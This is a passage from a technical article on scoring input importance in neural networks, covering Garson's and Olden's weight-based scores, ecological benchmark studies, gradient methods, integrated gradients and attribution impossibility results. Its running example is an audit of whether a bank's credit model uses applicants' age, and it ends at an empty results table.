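The connection weight scores, −0.93 for X1 and −0.21 for X2, make X1 appear more than four times as important as X2. They overstate the difference if the hidden units are logistic and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The constant of 13.12 then keeps the upper unit's value above 0.9999 for every input, so effectively all the variation in the output comes from the lower unit, where X1 matters only about 1.2 times as much as X2. The cancelling version of Garson's score also overstates X1's importance, giving it 72 per cent.

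Units of measurement also distort the scores. If the bank recorded age in years instead of decades, the same function would need weights of 0.2 and −0.2 on d, and the sum of absolute path products for d would drop from 4 to 0.4. Nonzero connection weight scores would shrink by the same factor. Developers often avoid this by scaling all inputs to a common range before training. For a model trained on raw inputs, an auditor can multiply each score by the input's standard deviation, so that it reflects a typical difference between applicants. Even then, NeuralNetTools warns against comparing scores between different models.

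### Networks with more layers

Garson designed his score for a single hidden layer, and NeuralNetTools stops with an error if the network has more. The connection weight score extends easily. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* gives it as a calculation that runs backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

score of unit i = Σ_j w_ij × (score of unit j in the next layer)

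An input's score is the sum, over every path from that input to the output, of the product of the weights along the path. The calculation gives the output a score of 1 and works back one layer at a time. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, an input has 10,000 paths, but the calculation takes only a few matrix multiplications. Some networks have skip connections, which join the inputs directly to the output. NeuralNetTools adds the weights of these connections to the total, with a caution that the original method did not cover them.

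The score remains easy to calculate as networks get deeper, but it becomes less informative. In a ReLU network, a path affects the output only when every unit along it is active. If each unit were active for half of the applicants, independently of the others, a path through one hidden layer would be active for half of them, and a path through ten layers for about one in a thousand. The score treats both paths as always active. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) likewise argues that the weights leaving a unit no longer reflect its importance once the unit is inactive, so scores built from weights are unlikely to work well in deep networks.

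Gedeon's 1997 alternative uses only the weights into the first two hidden layers, so later layers have no effect on the score. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes this restriction as a choice made for simplicity and speed, though the method can still be slow on large networks.

### Current use

Despite these weaknesses, researchers in chemistry, engineering and public health still train small networks on tables of measurements and use scores computed from the weights to report which inputs matter.

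*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (Kiasadr, Sajjadi and Baghayeri, 2025) describes two networks, one for the pollutant 2-nitrophenol and one for 4-nitrophenol. Both receive the same two peak currents, one associated with each pollutant. The paper reports that each network gives more importance to its own pollutant's current, and it prints the weights, so readers can check. For the 4-nitrophenol network, it reports that this current has 64% of the importance. The cancelling version reproduces that figure, and the output-weighted version gives 67%. For the 2-nitrophenol network, the paper reports 59%, but the printed weights give 50% under the cancelling version and 44% under the output-weighted version, so they don't support the claim about that network.

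Researchers have also used these scores to give policy advice. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, surveyed 10,885 residents of Wuhan and trained a network to predict happiness from ratings of their surroundings. Using what they called Garson's method, they attributed 25.6 per cent of the importance to health and comfort and 17.7 per cent to safety, and they used the results to recommend where the city should direct its efforts. They also described the two percentages as explained variance, which shares of absolute weight don't measure. Their printed formula contains no output weights and divides a sum of absolute weights by a sum of squared weights, so doubling every weight would halve the score. Their software may have used a different formula.

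Other recent papers apply the practice inconsistently. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, from July 2025, uses the formula with signed output weights. *Artificial intelligence-based modeling for accurate leaf area estimation in olive*, from January 2026, skips path products. It infers that leaf width matters more than length because width has larger input weights, although the network's output weights range from 0.545 to 30.613. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology*, from March 2026, ranks the settings of an extraction process by Olden's score. For oil yield, sonication time came first and sonication power second. A separate statistical model also found stronger evidence for time than for power, and this agreement is more persuasive than the score alone.

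The January 2026 study *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs* took more care over chance differences between training runs. It trained 50 networks for each outcome and reported the median score for each input. To get each score, it multiplied the weights along every path from the input through two hidden layers and added the products. The paper traces this measure to Garson's algorithm, but the formula is Olden's. The median describes what this way of training tends to produce, so it could hide a dependence on age in the one network that a bank deploys. Taking a median also doesn't fix cancellation, because a network that learned 2|d| could score near zero for d in every run.

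### What the weights can show without data

The best argument for reading weights is that it requires no examples. Methods that run data through the model can miss a dependence that the data never trigger. Suppose the bank's network had one more input, a flag t that is 0 for every applicant in the test data, and one more hidden unit, ReLU(t − 0.5), with an output weight of −20. The unit is off whenever t is 0, so the gradient for t is zero on every test applicant. Shuffling the flag also changes nothing, because every applicant has the same value. But the path product for t is −20, far larger in magnitude than any other in the network.

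An auditor who noticed this in the weights could confirm the dependence by setting t to 1 and seeing the risk score fall by 10 points. This test is necessary because the score computed from the weights leaves out the constant inside the ReLU. With ReLU(t − 5), a flag that only takes the values 0 and 1 could never switch the unit on, yet its weight-based score would still be −20. Weight-based scores might also miss a trigger that combines many inputs, such as a pattern of pixels, because no single input may have an unusual score.

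An auditor can also use the weights to show that an input has little effect. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so changing one of the network's inputs by 1 changes the network's output by at most the sum of that input's absolute path products. In the small network, these limits are 2 for a, 4 for d and 6 for r, while the actual maximum changes are 1, 2 and 0. If the limit for age were 0.001, a ten-year difference in age, with everything else fixed, would change the risk score by at most 0.001 points, even for kinds of applicants who never appear in the test data.

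This guarantee works in only one direction, because a large limit does not show that the model uses the input, as r demonstrates. The limit also tends to become too loose to be useful in deep networks, where absolute products add up across layers without cancelling. The guarantee also covers only the disallowed column, not its proxies.

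## What the ecological benchmarks found

Ecologists tried earlier than most to measure how well weight-based scores work on trained networks. They had begun to use neural networks to predict where and how densely species live, and wanted to know which habitat features mattered. Between 2003 and 2015, the journal *Ecological Modelling* published four comparisons of methods, each of which favoured a different one.

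### Four comparisons and four winners

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods on predicting the density of brown trout spawning nests. One method used partial derivatives, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. Another used the connection weights, in a simplified form of Garson's procedure. Each of the other five changed the inputs in a different way: perturbing an input, varying it while holding the rest fixed, setting it to its average, deleting it and its weights from the trained network, or adding and removing inputs one at a time.

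Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives because these gave the most complete results. They thought the weights and perturbation methods both ranked the inputs well, but said they "lack stability". Adding and removing inputs one at a time did worst.

Nobody knows what determines the density of trout nests, so this comparison could not show which method was right. Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right either. Setting an input to its average gave exactly the same result as deleting its weights, but these would be the same operation if the inputs had been scaled to average zero.

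The following year, Olden and colleagues raised the problem that the true ranking of the inputs was unknown. They simulated data from numerical relationships they had defined, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The connection weight score's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently put all the inputs in the right order, while the others found the first few or none. For scale, two orderings of five inputs that differ only by one swap of neighbours have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.9.

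The connection weight score came first and Garson's score came last. Only Garson's ranking contradicted the 2003 results of Gevrey and colleagues, because the connection weight score was not among the seven methods they compared.

Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, tested a method that randomizes each input in turn and measures how much predictive ability the network loses. They simulated datasets with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (collinear inputs are correlated with one another) and repeated the analysis on networks trained on each dataset. Their method ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and did as well as or better than the connection weight score. Because their method made no ranking errors, this comparison doesn't show how accurate the connection weight score was. They also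 noted that randomizing inputs requires no assumptions about the network's architecture.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most of the systematic comparisons shared a set of methodological shortcomings, and ran a simulation meant to avoid them. In every simulated sample, Garson's score, which Olden and colleagues had ranked last, was preferable to the connection weight score, which they had ranked first.

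This reversal had little effect on later users. Three years later, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* still reported that Olden's score had outperformed Garson's in various simulations. In medicine, *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* describes the connection weight score as proven to be reliable, although it acknowledges that no such method is a gold standard. That study used the score to rank genes in a multilayer network, and genes that earlier research had linked to blood pressure ranked relatively high. This is some evidence that the score can identify biologically relevant genes, but weaker evidence that it shows which genes the network used, because a network can also rely on other genes that vary with the known ones.

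### Why the winner changed

The abstracts of the three simulation studies omit the number of networks trained and the exact rules that generated the data, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. Several features of a benchmark can produce such a reversal.

A benchmark's results depend partly on how it treats signs. Suppose the true coefficients of three inputs are 3, 1 and −2. Their order is 3, 1, −2 by value and 3, −2, 1 by size. The rank correlation between these orders is 0.5, so a method that recovers one order perfectly would score only 0.5 in a benchmark that treats the other as the truth. Mendez and colleagues match the connection weight score with the signed coefficients of a standard linear method, and Garson's score with that method's unsigned measure of importance. A benchmark that ranks inputs by signed effects puts Garson's score at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it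 detects reliance.

The shape of the relationship can also change the winner, as the following two networks show. In both, d has twice the effect of a.

The output of the first is

ReLU(2d) − ReLU(−2d) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a + 2d

and the output of the second is

ReLU(a + 2d) + ReLU(−a − 2d) = |a + 2d|

| Function | Connection weight score for a and d | Garson's score for a and d |
|---|---|---|
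| a + 2d | 2 and 4 | 50% and 50% |
| \|a + 2d\| | 0 and 0 | 33% and 67% |

On the straight-line function, Olden's connection weight score gets both the ranking and the ratio right, while Garson's score gives a tie. On the curved one, the connection weight score detects nothing and Garson's is exactly right. (The cancelling and output-weighted versions agree here, because all the output weights have size 1.) A researcher who simulated only one of these kinds of function would therefore recommend whichever score worked on it. Curvature may explain part of the reversal, since the title of Fischer's paper refers to a network's "nonlinear regression function". It may also have helped Kemp and colleagues' method, since their data included nonlinear relationships.

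In some other networks, the scores give nearly the same ranking. Ding and colleagues found that the output-weighted version of Garson's score and the connection weight score ranked the inputs of their enzyme network identically. One hidden unit dominates that network, and each input has only one path through that unit, so almost nothing cancels in the signed sum. If training tends to produce such networks in a benchmark, the choice of score will make little difference there, and the result will not carry over to networks that rely on many hidden units.

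Olden et al. and Kemp et al. also used the relationship in the simulated data as the ground truth. When a ranking disagreed with it, either the score misrepresented the network or the network had learned a different relationship.

### Nearly equal error, very different weights

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, ran an experiment that shows how hard these two explanations are to separate. They work on forecasting quantities such as river flow. They generated a series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

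x(t) = 0.3 x(t−1) − 0.6 x(t−4) − 0.5 x(t−9) + noise

They then trained networks to predict the next value. One network received only the three relevant inputs and had no hidden units. Another received all 15 preceding values and had two hidden units. The table gives the connection weight scores for the relevant inputs and for two irrelevant ones, followed by each network's typical prediction error on the noisy data.

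| Input | True coefficient | Score with 3 inputs | Score with 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(t−1) | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| x(t−4) | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| x(t−9) | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| x(t−12) | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| x(t−13) | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The scores for the three-input network are close to the truth, as expected for a network with no hidden units. In the larger network, the two highest scores belong to inputs that have no influence on the series. The larger network still has a slightly smaller error, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

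Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship from chance patterns in the noise. That is a reasonable reading of the weights, but it may overstate how much the network relied on x(t−12) and x(t−13). The plotted outputs of the two networks almost coincided. If the larger network's prediction rose by about 3.5 for every unit of x(t−12) and again for every unit of x(t−13), it could hardly have matched a network that never received either value. Its nonlinear hidden units probably damped the effect of these inputs, so the score, which ignores damping, would have exaggerated that effect. Changing x(t−12) alone and observing the output would have measured the network's dependence on it directly.

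Kingston and colleagues also used a procedure, proposed by Olden and Jackson in 2002, that can guard against scores that arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the training examples, which destroys any real relationship between inputs and outcomes, then trains a new network on the shuffled data and records its scores. After many repetitions, an input counts as significant only if its score in the original network exceeds 95 per cent of its scores from the shuffled data. Kingston and colleagues removed the insignificant inputs and hidden units, retrained, and repeated the procedure until everything left was significant. This took four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another, but both ended with exactly the three right inputs and no hidden units.

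If a bank supplied its training data and code, an auditor could use shuffled outcomes to see how large a score for age noise alone can produce. The auditor should not then prune and retrain the network, because the result, even if it modeled default better, would not be the network that scores the bank's applicants.

### The same function with different scores

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. If the attribution score for age changes from run to run, the networks may differ in how they use age, in which case the score should change. But the score can also change when the networks compute the same thing.

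Consider the function a + 1.5d, where d is again age in decades. One run might build it from two pairs of hidden units:

ReLU(1.5d) − ReLU(−1.5d) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

Another run might use a single unit for age, with a constant that keeps it switched on:

ReLU(1.5d + 15) − 15 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

The unit ReLU(1.5d + 15) outputs zero only for someone more than a hundred years younger than average, so the two networks give every real applicant the same output. The connection weight score for debt (a) is 2 in both networks. The score for age (d) is 3 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so age ranks above debt in the first network and below it in the second.

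An auditor can tell which kind of instability is present by changing the age of the same applicants in both networks. If the outputs change by the same amounts, the attribution scores differ only because training arranged the weights differently.

Researchers often average over many runs to deal with this instability. In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, Watts and Worner trained a thousand networks for each of four insect pests to predict whether the species was present in each of 459 regions of the world, using 135 climate variables. They trained each network on a different random part of the data, then ranked the inputs for each species by their average connection weight score.

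To check the ranking, Watts and Worner took inputs from the top of the list until they made up 10 per cent of the total score, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. At each step they trained new networks on these top-ranked inputs and others on the same number of randomly picked inputs. The top-ranked inputs gave better results in all 36 comparisons, nine for each species. Watts and Worner measured the fit to the training data rather than to new regions because they wanted to know how the inputs affected learning.

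This is good evidence that the average score contains information, but beating a random choice is a weak test. The scores were also spread across many of the 135 variables, with the top 31 accounting for half of the total for the common fruit fly and the top 35 for the cabbage aphid. A ranking could misplace many of the variables in the middle and still beat a random draw. An audit of one particular input may depend on the order in the middle, since a lender's model might put moderate weight on age and much more on debt.

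Like the median in the diabetes study, this kind of average describes what training tends to produce, and the deployed network's score can be far from it.

### Training with weight decay

Weight decay might also make weights more informative. It pulls every weight towards zero during training, so that only those that reduce the error enough stay large. In the small network that computes a + 2|d|, it should remove the irrelevant input r, because shrinking the weights for r does not increase the error. It would not correct the connection weight score for d, because the network needs both of the units whose path products cancel.

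In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (2000), Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa tested whether weight decay helps in practice. They applied 16 input-ranking methods to seven classification problems, including credit approval, heart disease and breast cancer. They scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 and added one useless input made of random numbers. For each problem, they trained ten networks with weight decay and ten without, then averaged each input's scores over each set of ten.

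The benchmarks tested each method's ranking of inputs by removing them one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and training at least ten new networks on each remaining set. A method did well if networks trained on at least one of these sets had high accuracy on test data. If accuracy was tied, the result with fewer inputs counted as better.

Weight decay helped some of the worst methods and hurt several of the better ones. A method based on variation in the weights connected to each input improved on six of the seven problems and got worse on one. A method that estimates each input's contribution from weights throughout the network, much as path products do, improved on one and got worse on five. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa advised against using weight decay for this purpose.

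Without weight decay, the best and the worst of the 16 methods both measured how much performance fell when an input was set to a fixed value. Two methods that used only the sizes of the weights came second and third. The details of a method apparently mattered at least as much as the family it belonged to.

The credit data show a limit of this kind of test. With weight decay, 12 of the 16 methods selected a single input, which gave 88 per cent accuracy by itself. The best result for any method was 89.4 per cent, with eight inputs. Methods that rank the same dominant input first get nearly the same result here however they rank the others, which could easily include a disallowed feature. As in Watts and Worner's comparison, a method also scores well if it finds inputs that help new networks predict, even if the network it was applied to used different ones.

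An auditor usually can't control how the bank trained its model, and retraining it with weight decay would produce a new model to audit. It is still worth asking whether the bank used weight decay, because a network trained without it is more likely to contain large weights that do nothing.

### When the inputs are correlated

Most of the ecological work so far concerned neural networks and their weights. In *Testing the ability of species distribution models to infer variable importance*, Smith and Santos (2020) asked more generally whether models that predict a species' range can show which variables shape it. They simulated landscapes and species and trained three types of model: generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each input; Maxent, which compares the places where a species occurs with the surrounding landscape; and boosted regression trees, which combine many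 small decision trees.

They then permuted the values of each input and measured the effect by the correlation between the predictions before and after, and by the loss of predictive accuracy. They used an "omniscient" model as the known answer. In *adamlilith/enmSdmPredImport*, the software that accompanies the study, Smith describes this model as always correct.

In the simplest case, where only one of two variables influenced the species, the models could not reliably tell which one it was when the correlation between them was above 0.7 or below -0.7. They also failed when there were too few recorded occurrences (the threshold varied between 8 and 64), when the species occupied more than half of the landscape, and when the study area was small. When both variables mattered but one mattered more, the models exaggerated the effect of the stronger one. When both mattered equally, the models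 underestimated their effects for species with narrow or intermediate requirements. Interactions between the variables did not change the conclusions about importance.

The additive models and Maxent separated the variables more reliably than the trees did, but no type of model consistently got the size of the effects right. Permutation was more robust than measures built into a particular algorithm, such as Maxent's own. Models with high predictive accuracy could still give wrong importance scores.

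A little algebra shows why correlation does so much damage. Let u be a variable that fully determines an outcome, and v one that has no effect on it. Both have variance 1, and r is the correlation between them. The right model outputs u. A model that outputs the average of u and v instead has an average squared error of

(1 − r) / 2

If the variables are uncorrelated, the error is 0.5, half the variance of the outcome, and training will push the model away from v. The error falls to 0.15 at a correlation of 0.7 and to 0.025 at 0.95. With noisy data or few examples, such a small penalty may be indistinguishable from none during training.

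Shuffling u or v changes the averaging model's output by the same amount. This correctly reflects how the model uses the two variables, but not how they affect the species. Smith and Santos's results therefore show that a model may well have learned to use the wrong variable when correlations exceed 0.7, not that permutation misdescribes the model. If u is an allowed feature and v is age, which is disallowed, a bank could end up with a model that relies on age even though age has no effect on default and nobody intended the model to use it.

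Murray and Conner (2009) simulated a related case in ordinary regression, with a spurious variable that was correlated with the other predictors but not with the outcome. They compared six common statistics of importance and found that only the simple correlation with the outcome identified the variable as spurious. They recommended using that correlation to discard such variables before ranking the rest. Their variable is a suppressor, like x2 in the model x1 − x2. The recommendation makes sense for ecologists deciding what to manage, but an auditor who followed it would discard x2 even though the finished model depends on it.

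### Choosing a score for an audit

The dispute over Olden's and Garson's scores gives an auditor no good reason to prefer either one in general. Olden's connection weight score has the best single result, but it is most trustworthy when the network is close to linear, and the auditor doesn't need it then. Fitting a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's own outputs would show how linear the model is, and its coefficients would give each input's effect directly.

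A bank's model is also likely to differ from the ecologists' small networks in its number of layers, its hidden units and the correlations among its inputs. An auditor with access to the training code can build a more relevant benchmark from the bank's records. The auditor keeps the applicants' columns unchanged, which preserves their correlations, and replaces the recorded outcomes with ones computed from a chosen rule. In one version the rule ignores age, in another risk rises steadily with age, and in a third it rises with distance from the average age, as in a + 2|d|. The auditor trains several networks on each version with the bank's code, edits some applicants' ages to see which networks use age, and then calculates the weight-based scores.

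The auditor then counts how often each score misses a network that uses age and how often it flags one that does not. If the connection weight score detected the use of age in nearly all the networks trained on the steady rule but in few of those trained on the third rule, a low score for the bank's real model would be weak evidence that the model ignores age.

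## Scoring inputs from gradients

A score computed from the weights can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Gradients don't have this weakness, because a slope depends only on the function. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights, which could hide age's influence in one version of Garson's score, leaves every slope the same. The two networks for a + 1.5d had connection weight scores of 3 and 1.5 for age, but both have a slope of 1.5 for age. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this property implementation invariance and argues that every attribution method should have it.

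The small network's output is f = a + 2|d|. Its slope with respect to a, written ∂f/∂a, is 1 for every applicant. Its slope with respect to r is 0 because the two units that receive r cancel each other out. Its slope with respect to d is 2 for applicants older than average and −2 for younger ones.

### Averaging slopes over applicants

An auditor needs one number for each input, and taking the mean of these slopes hides the problem. If half of the applicants are older than average and half are younger, the 2s and −2s cancel. The ecologists' partial derivatives method, which Gevrey and colleagues preferred, squares each slope before averaging over the N examples:

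mean squared gradient of input i = (1/N) Σ (∂f/∂x_i)²

| Summary of the slopes | a | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The mean squared gradient ranks the three inputs correctly, which no weight-based formula did. It also works on the network in which age raised the risk score of applicants with high debt and lowered it for those with low debt. Both inputs had a connection weight score of zero in that network, but each has a mean squared gradient of 2 if a and d are independent and have the same symmetric distribution.

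*NeuralSens* reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each input's gradients. Its worked example is a network trained on data from Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, with a third input that has no effect on Y. The gradients for X1 had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2, as the true gradient of 2·X1 implies. For the third input, both numbers were near 0. The package's guide treats a large standard deviation as a sign of a nonlinear effect, but an interaction with another input can also produce one.

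Slopes that change sign are common in real data. In Madrid, electricity demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. A network that *NeuralSens* trained on daily demand had negative slopes for temperature in winter and positive ones in summer, much like the slopes for age in the small network.

Gradient scores depend on the inputs' units, as weights do. With age in years instead of decades, the slope for d is 0.2 or −0.2 and the mean squared gradient is 0.04, so age would rank below debt. *NeuralSens* therefore tells users to normalize the inputs first.

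Researchers who study how networks learn use a larger version of the same quantity, the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It is a square table with a row and a column for each input. Each entry is the average product of two inputs' gradients, so the diagonal holds the mean squared gradients, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains. According to *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), the AGOP closely matches a table built from the first layer's weights, with a correlation above 0.97 on four tasks that classified photographs of faces.

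The diagonal of that weight table holds each input's sum of squared weights. In the small network, these sums are 2 for a, 8 for d and 18 for r, while the mean squared gradients are 1, 4 and 0. The two sets of values aren't proportional, so any match between them must come from training, and an auditor can't assume it for a network that somebody has edited.

### When a slope differs from a real change

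A slope gives the effect of a tiny change. Making someone who is ten years older than average twenty years younger would leave the risk score the same, because d would go from 1 to −1. But the slope for age at the starting point is 2, so a straight-line projection would give a 4-point drop.

This matters most for columns with only two values. If d can only be −1 or +1, switching an applicant from one value to the other never changes the output. The mean squared gradient is still 4, because the gradient measures how the output would change if d moved slightly away from −1 or +1, to values no applicant has.

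The opposite error is also possible. Let s be a column coded 0 for men and 1 for women, and let a network include the term

ReLU(4s − 1) − ReLU(4s − 3)

Suppose a network adds 2 points to an applicant's score for women and 0 for men, using a function that is flat at both codes. The gradient with respect to the sex column is then zero for every applicant, even though the column affects the score. For a column like this, the auditor should swap the codes and run the model again.

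For inputs that vary continuously, a theorem connects squared slopes to real changes. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, consider inputs that are independent of one another and ask what share of the output's variance involves input i, alone or in combination with others. That share is at most

C × (mean squared gradient of i) / (variance of the output)

where C depends on how input i varies and equals 1 for a standard normal distribution. If a and d in the small network are both standard normal, the output's variance is about 2.45. The limit for a is 1/2.45, or 41 per cent, which is exactly its share. The limit for d is 163 per cent, while its share is 59 per cent. The limit can therefore clear an input but can't convict one. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as unimportant if its limit is below, say, 5 per cent.

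An auditor often can't use this guarantee because age and debt are rarely independent among real applicants. The theorem also fails when an input's values have a gap between them, as with the codes for sex. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that it fails for some distributions in which extreme values are common.

Two models can make almost the same predictions and have very different derivatives, so *NeuralSens* goes too far in claiming that a network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives regardless of how it was trained. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000d) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but the slope of the added term swings between −10 and 10, and its mean squared gradient is 50. This example is extreme, but slopes in deep ReLU networks do vary erratically from one input to the next, so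 a large squared gradient should be checked with a realistic change in the input.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

In a linear model, an analyst can explain one prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value. Gradient times input does the same with slopes:

score of i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

For the applicant with a = 1, d = −2 and r = 1, the scores are 1 for a, (−2) × (−2) = 4 for d, and 0 for r. They add up to the output of 5, as they always do in a ReLU network without added constants, but not always in networks with them. The hidden trigger from earlier, a flag t, contributes −20 × ReLU(t − 0.5) to the output. When t is 1, the slope and the score are both −20, but switching the flag on lowers the output by only 10.

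Saturation causes a worse error. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x no credit, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline b, which stands for the absence of the features. It averages the slopes along the straight line from b to x:

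score of i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the saturated function with b = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in output. For the hidden trigger it gives −10. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at somewhere between 20 and 300 points.

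Integrated gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. SHAP values are also complete, but can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. For an audit, though, the integrated gradients score of zero for x2 is misleading because the function does rely on x2. Lowering x2 from 3 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

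### The choice of baseline

In the small network, the integrated gradients score for age is 2|d| − 2|b|, where b is the baseline age. For an applicant with d = 1, the score is 2 when the baseline is the average age (b = 0) and 0 when b = −1. The second score is 0 because the slope is −2 over the first half of the path from −1 to 1 and 2 over the second half, so the two halves cancel.

Both scores are correct as comparisons. This applicant gets 2 points more than someone of average age and the same number as someone ten years younger than average. The zero is not evidence that the network ignores age.

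Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. But x_i − b_i is then zero for every black pixel, so a black mark left by a hospital's scanner gets no credit however much the model depends on it. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of each input and a random draw from the training data. Averaging over many random baselines doesn't remove the problem for a single applicant. If ages are standard normal, the score for age becomes 2|d| − 1.6, which is zero for anyone eight years from the average.

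An auditor can reduce the danger by scoring many applicants and looking at the sizes of the scores before averaging them. With any fixed baseline, the small network's scores for age form a V when plotted against age, a pattern that can't be mistaken for no effect.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Many users consider integrated gradients and SHAP more reliable than plain gradients, partly because their scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such scores can fail to beat guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a particular example.

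Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. "Linear" means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. They imagine a user who looks at a feature's score and decides between two possible behaviours, for example that small changes in age affect the output or that they don't. The test's sensitivity is its chance of flagging a model that responds to age, and its specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

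specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, already reaches this limit.

A few examples of how age could enter a risk score show why. The applicant has d = 1, and the baseline has d = 0.

| Age's contribution to the output | Slope at d = 1 | Complete and linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 2 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 by d = 0.5, then stays at 2 | 0 | 2 |
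| 2\|d − 0.5\| | 2 | 0 |

The score must equal the contribution at d = 1 minus the contribution at d = 0. That difference does not constrain the slope at d = 1, so a score of 2 is possible whether or not the model responds to small changes in age, and a score of 0 is possible even if it does respond.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods are right, or to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

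The theorem shows that even if an attribution method meets both of the theorem's requirements, a user can't infer the model's behaviour from the score. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The worst case over all possible models may be unlike the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. To find the correct answers against which to check each method, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting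 whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

This is strong evidence against using complete scores to predict the effect of a small change, but weaker evidence about audits. The test used changes small enough to favour slopes, while an auditor may care about a twenty-year difference in age. The theorem also concerns the score for a single example, but an auditor can compute scores for thousands of applicants.

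Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model many times. Suppose the auditor knows that the risk score can't change by more than 2 points per decade of age, and wants to find any departure of 1 point or more from an applicant's present score within a range of forty years. The score takes at least five years to move 1 point, so any such departure makes it differ from its present value over at least five years of the range. A random age therefore has at least a one in eight chance of revealing the departure, and twenty random ages have at least a 93 per cent chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries to guarantee a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

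### A benchmark on tabular data

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested gradient methods on tables of numbers with a known rule. Each simulated dataset had 5,000 rows, 20 inputs and three classes. A formula gave each class a score, and the class with the highest score after some added noise became the label. The formulas came in three kinds:

- **Linear:** each score was a weighted sum of the same five inputs.
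- **Sparse nonlinear:** the scores were sin(x0) + x1², x2·x3 + x4, and cos(x0 + x1) + x3².
- **Interaction:** the scores were x0·x1 + x2, x3·x4 + x5, and x0·x3 + x1·x4.

The remaining 14 or 15 inputs were pure noise. Katakam trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each dataset and repeated everything with four random seeds. The benchmark compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and a new method, AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG removes the AGOP table's weakest directions, multiplies an example's gradient by the resulting table, and then multiplies each result by the input's distance from its mean.

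The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the known answer, followed by the share of its total score that went to noise inputs.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
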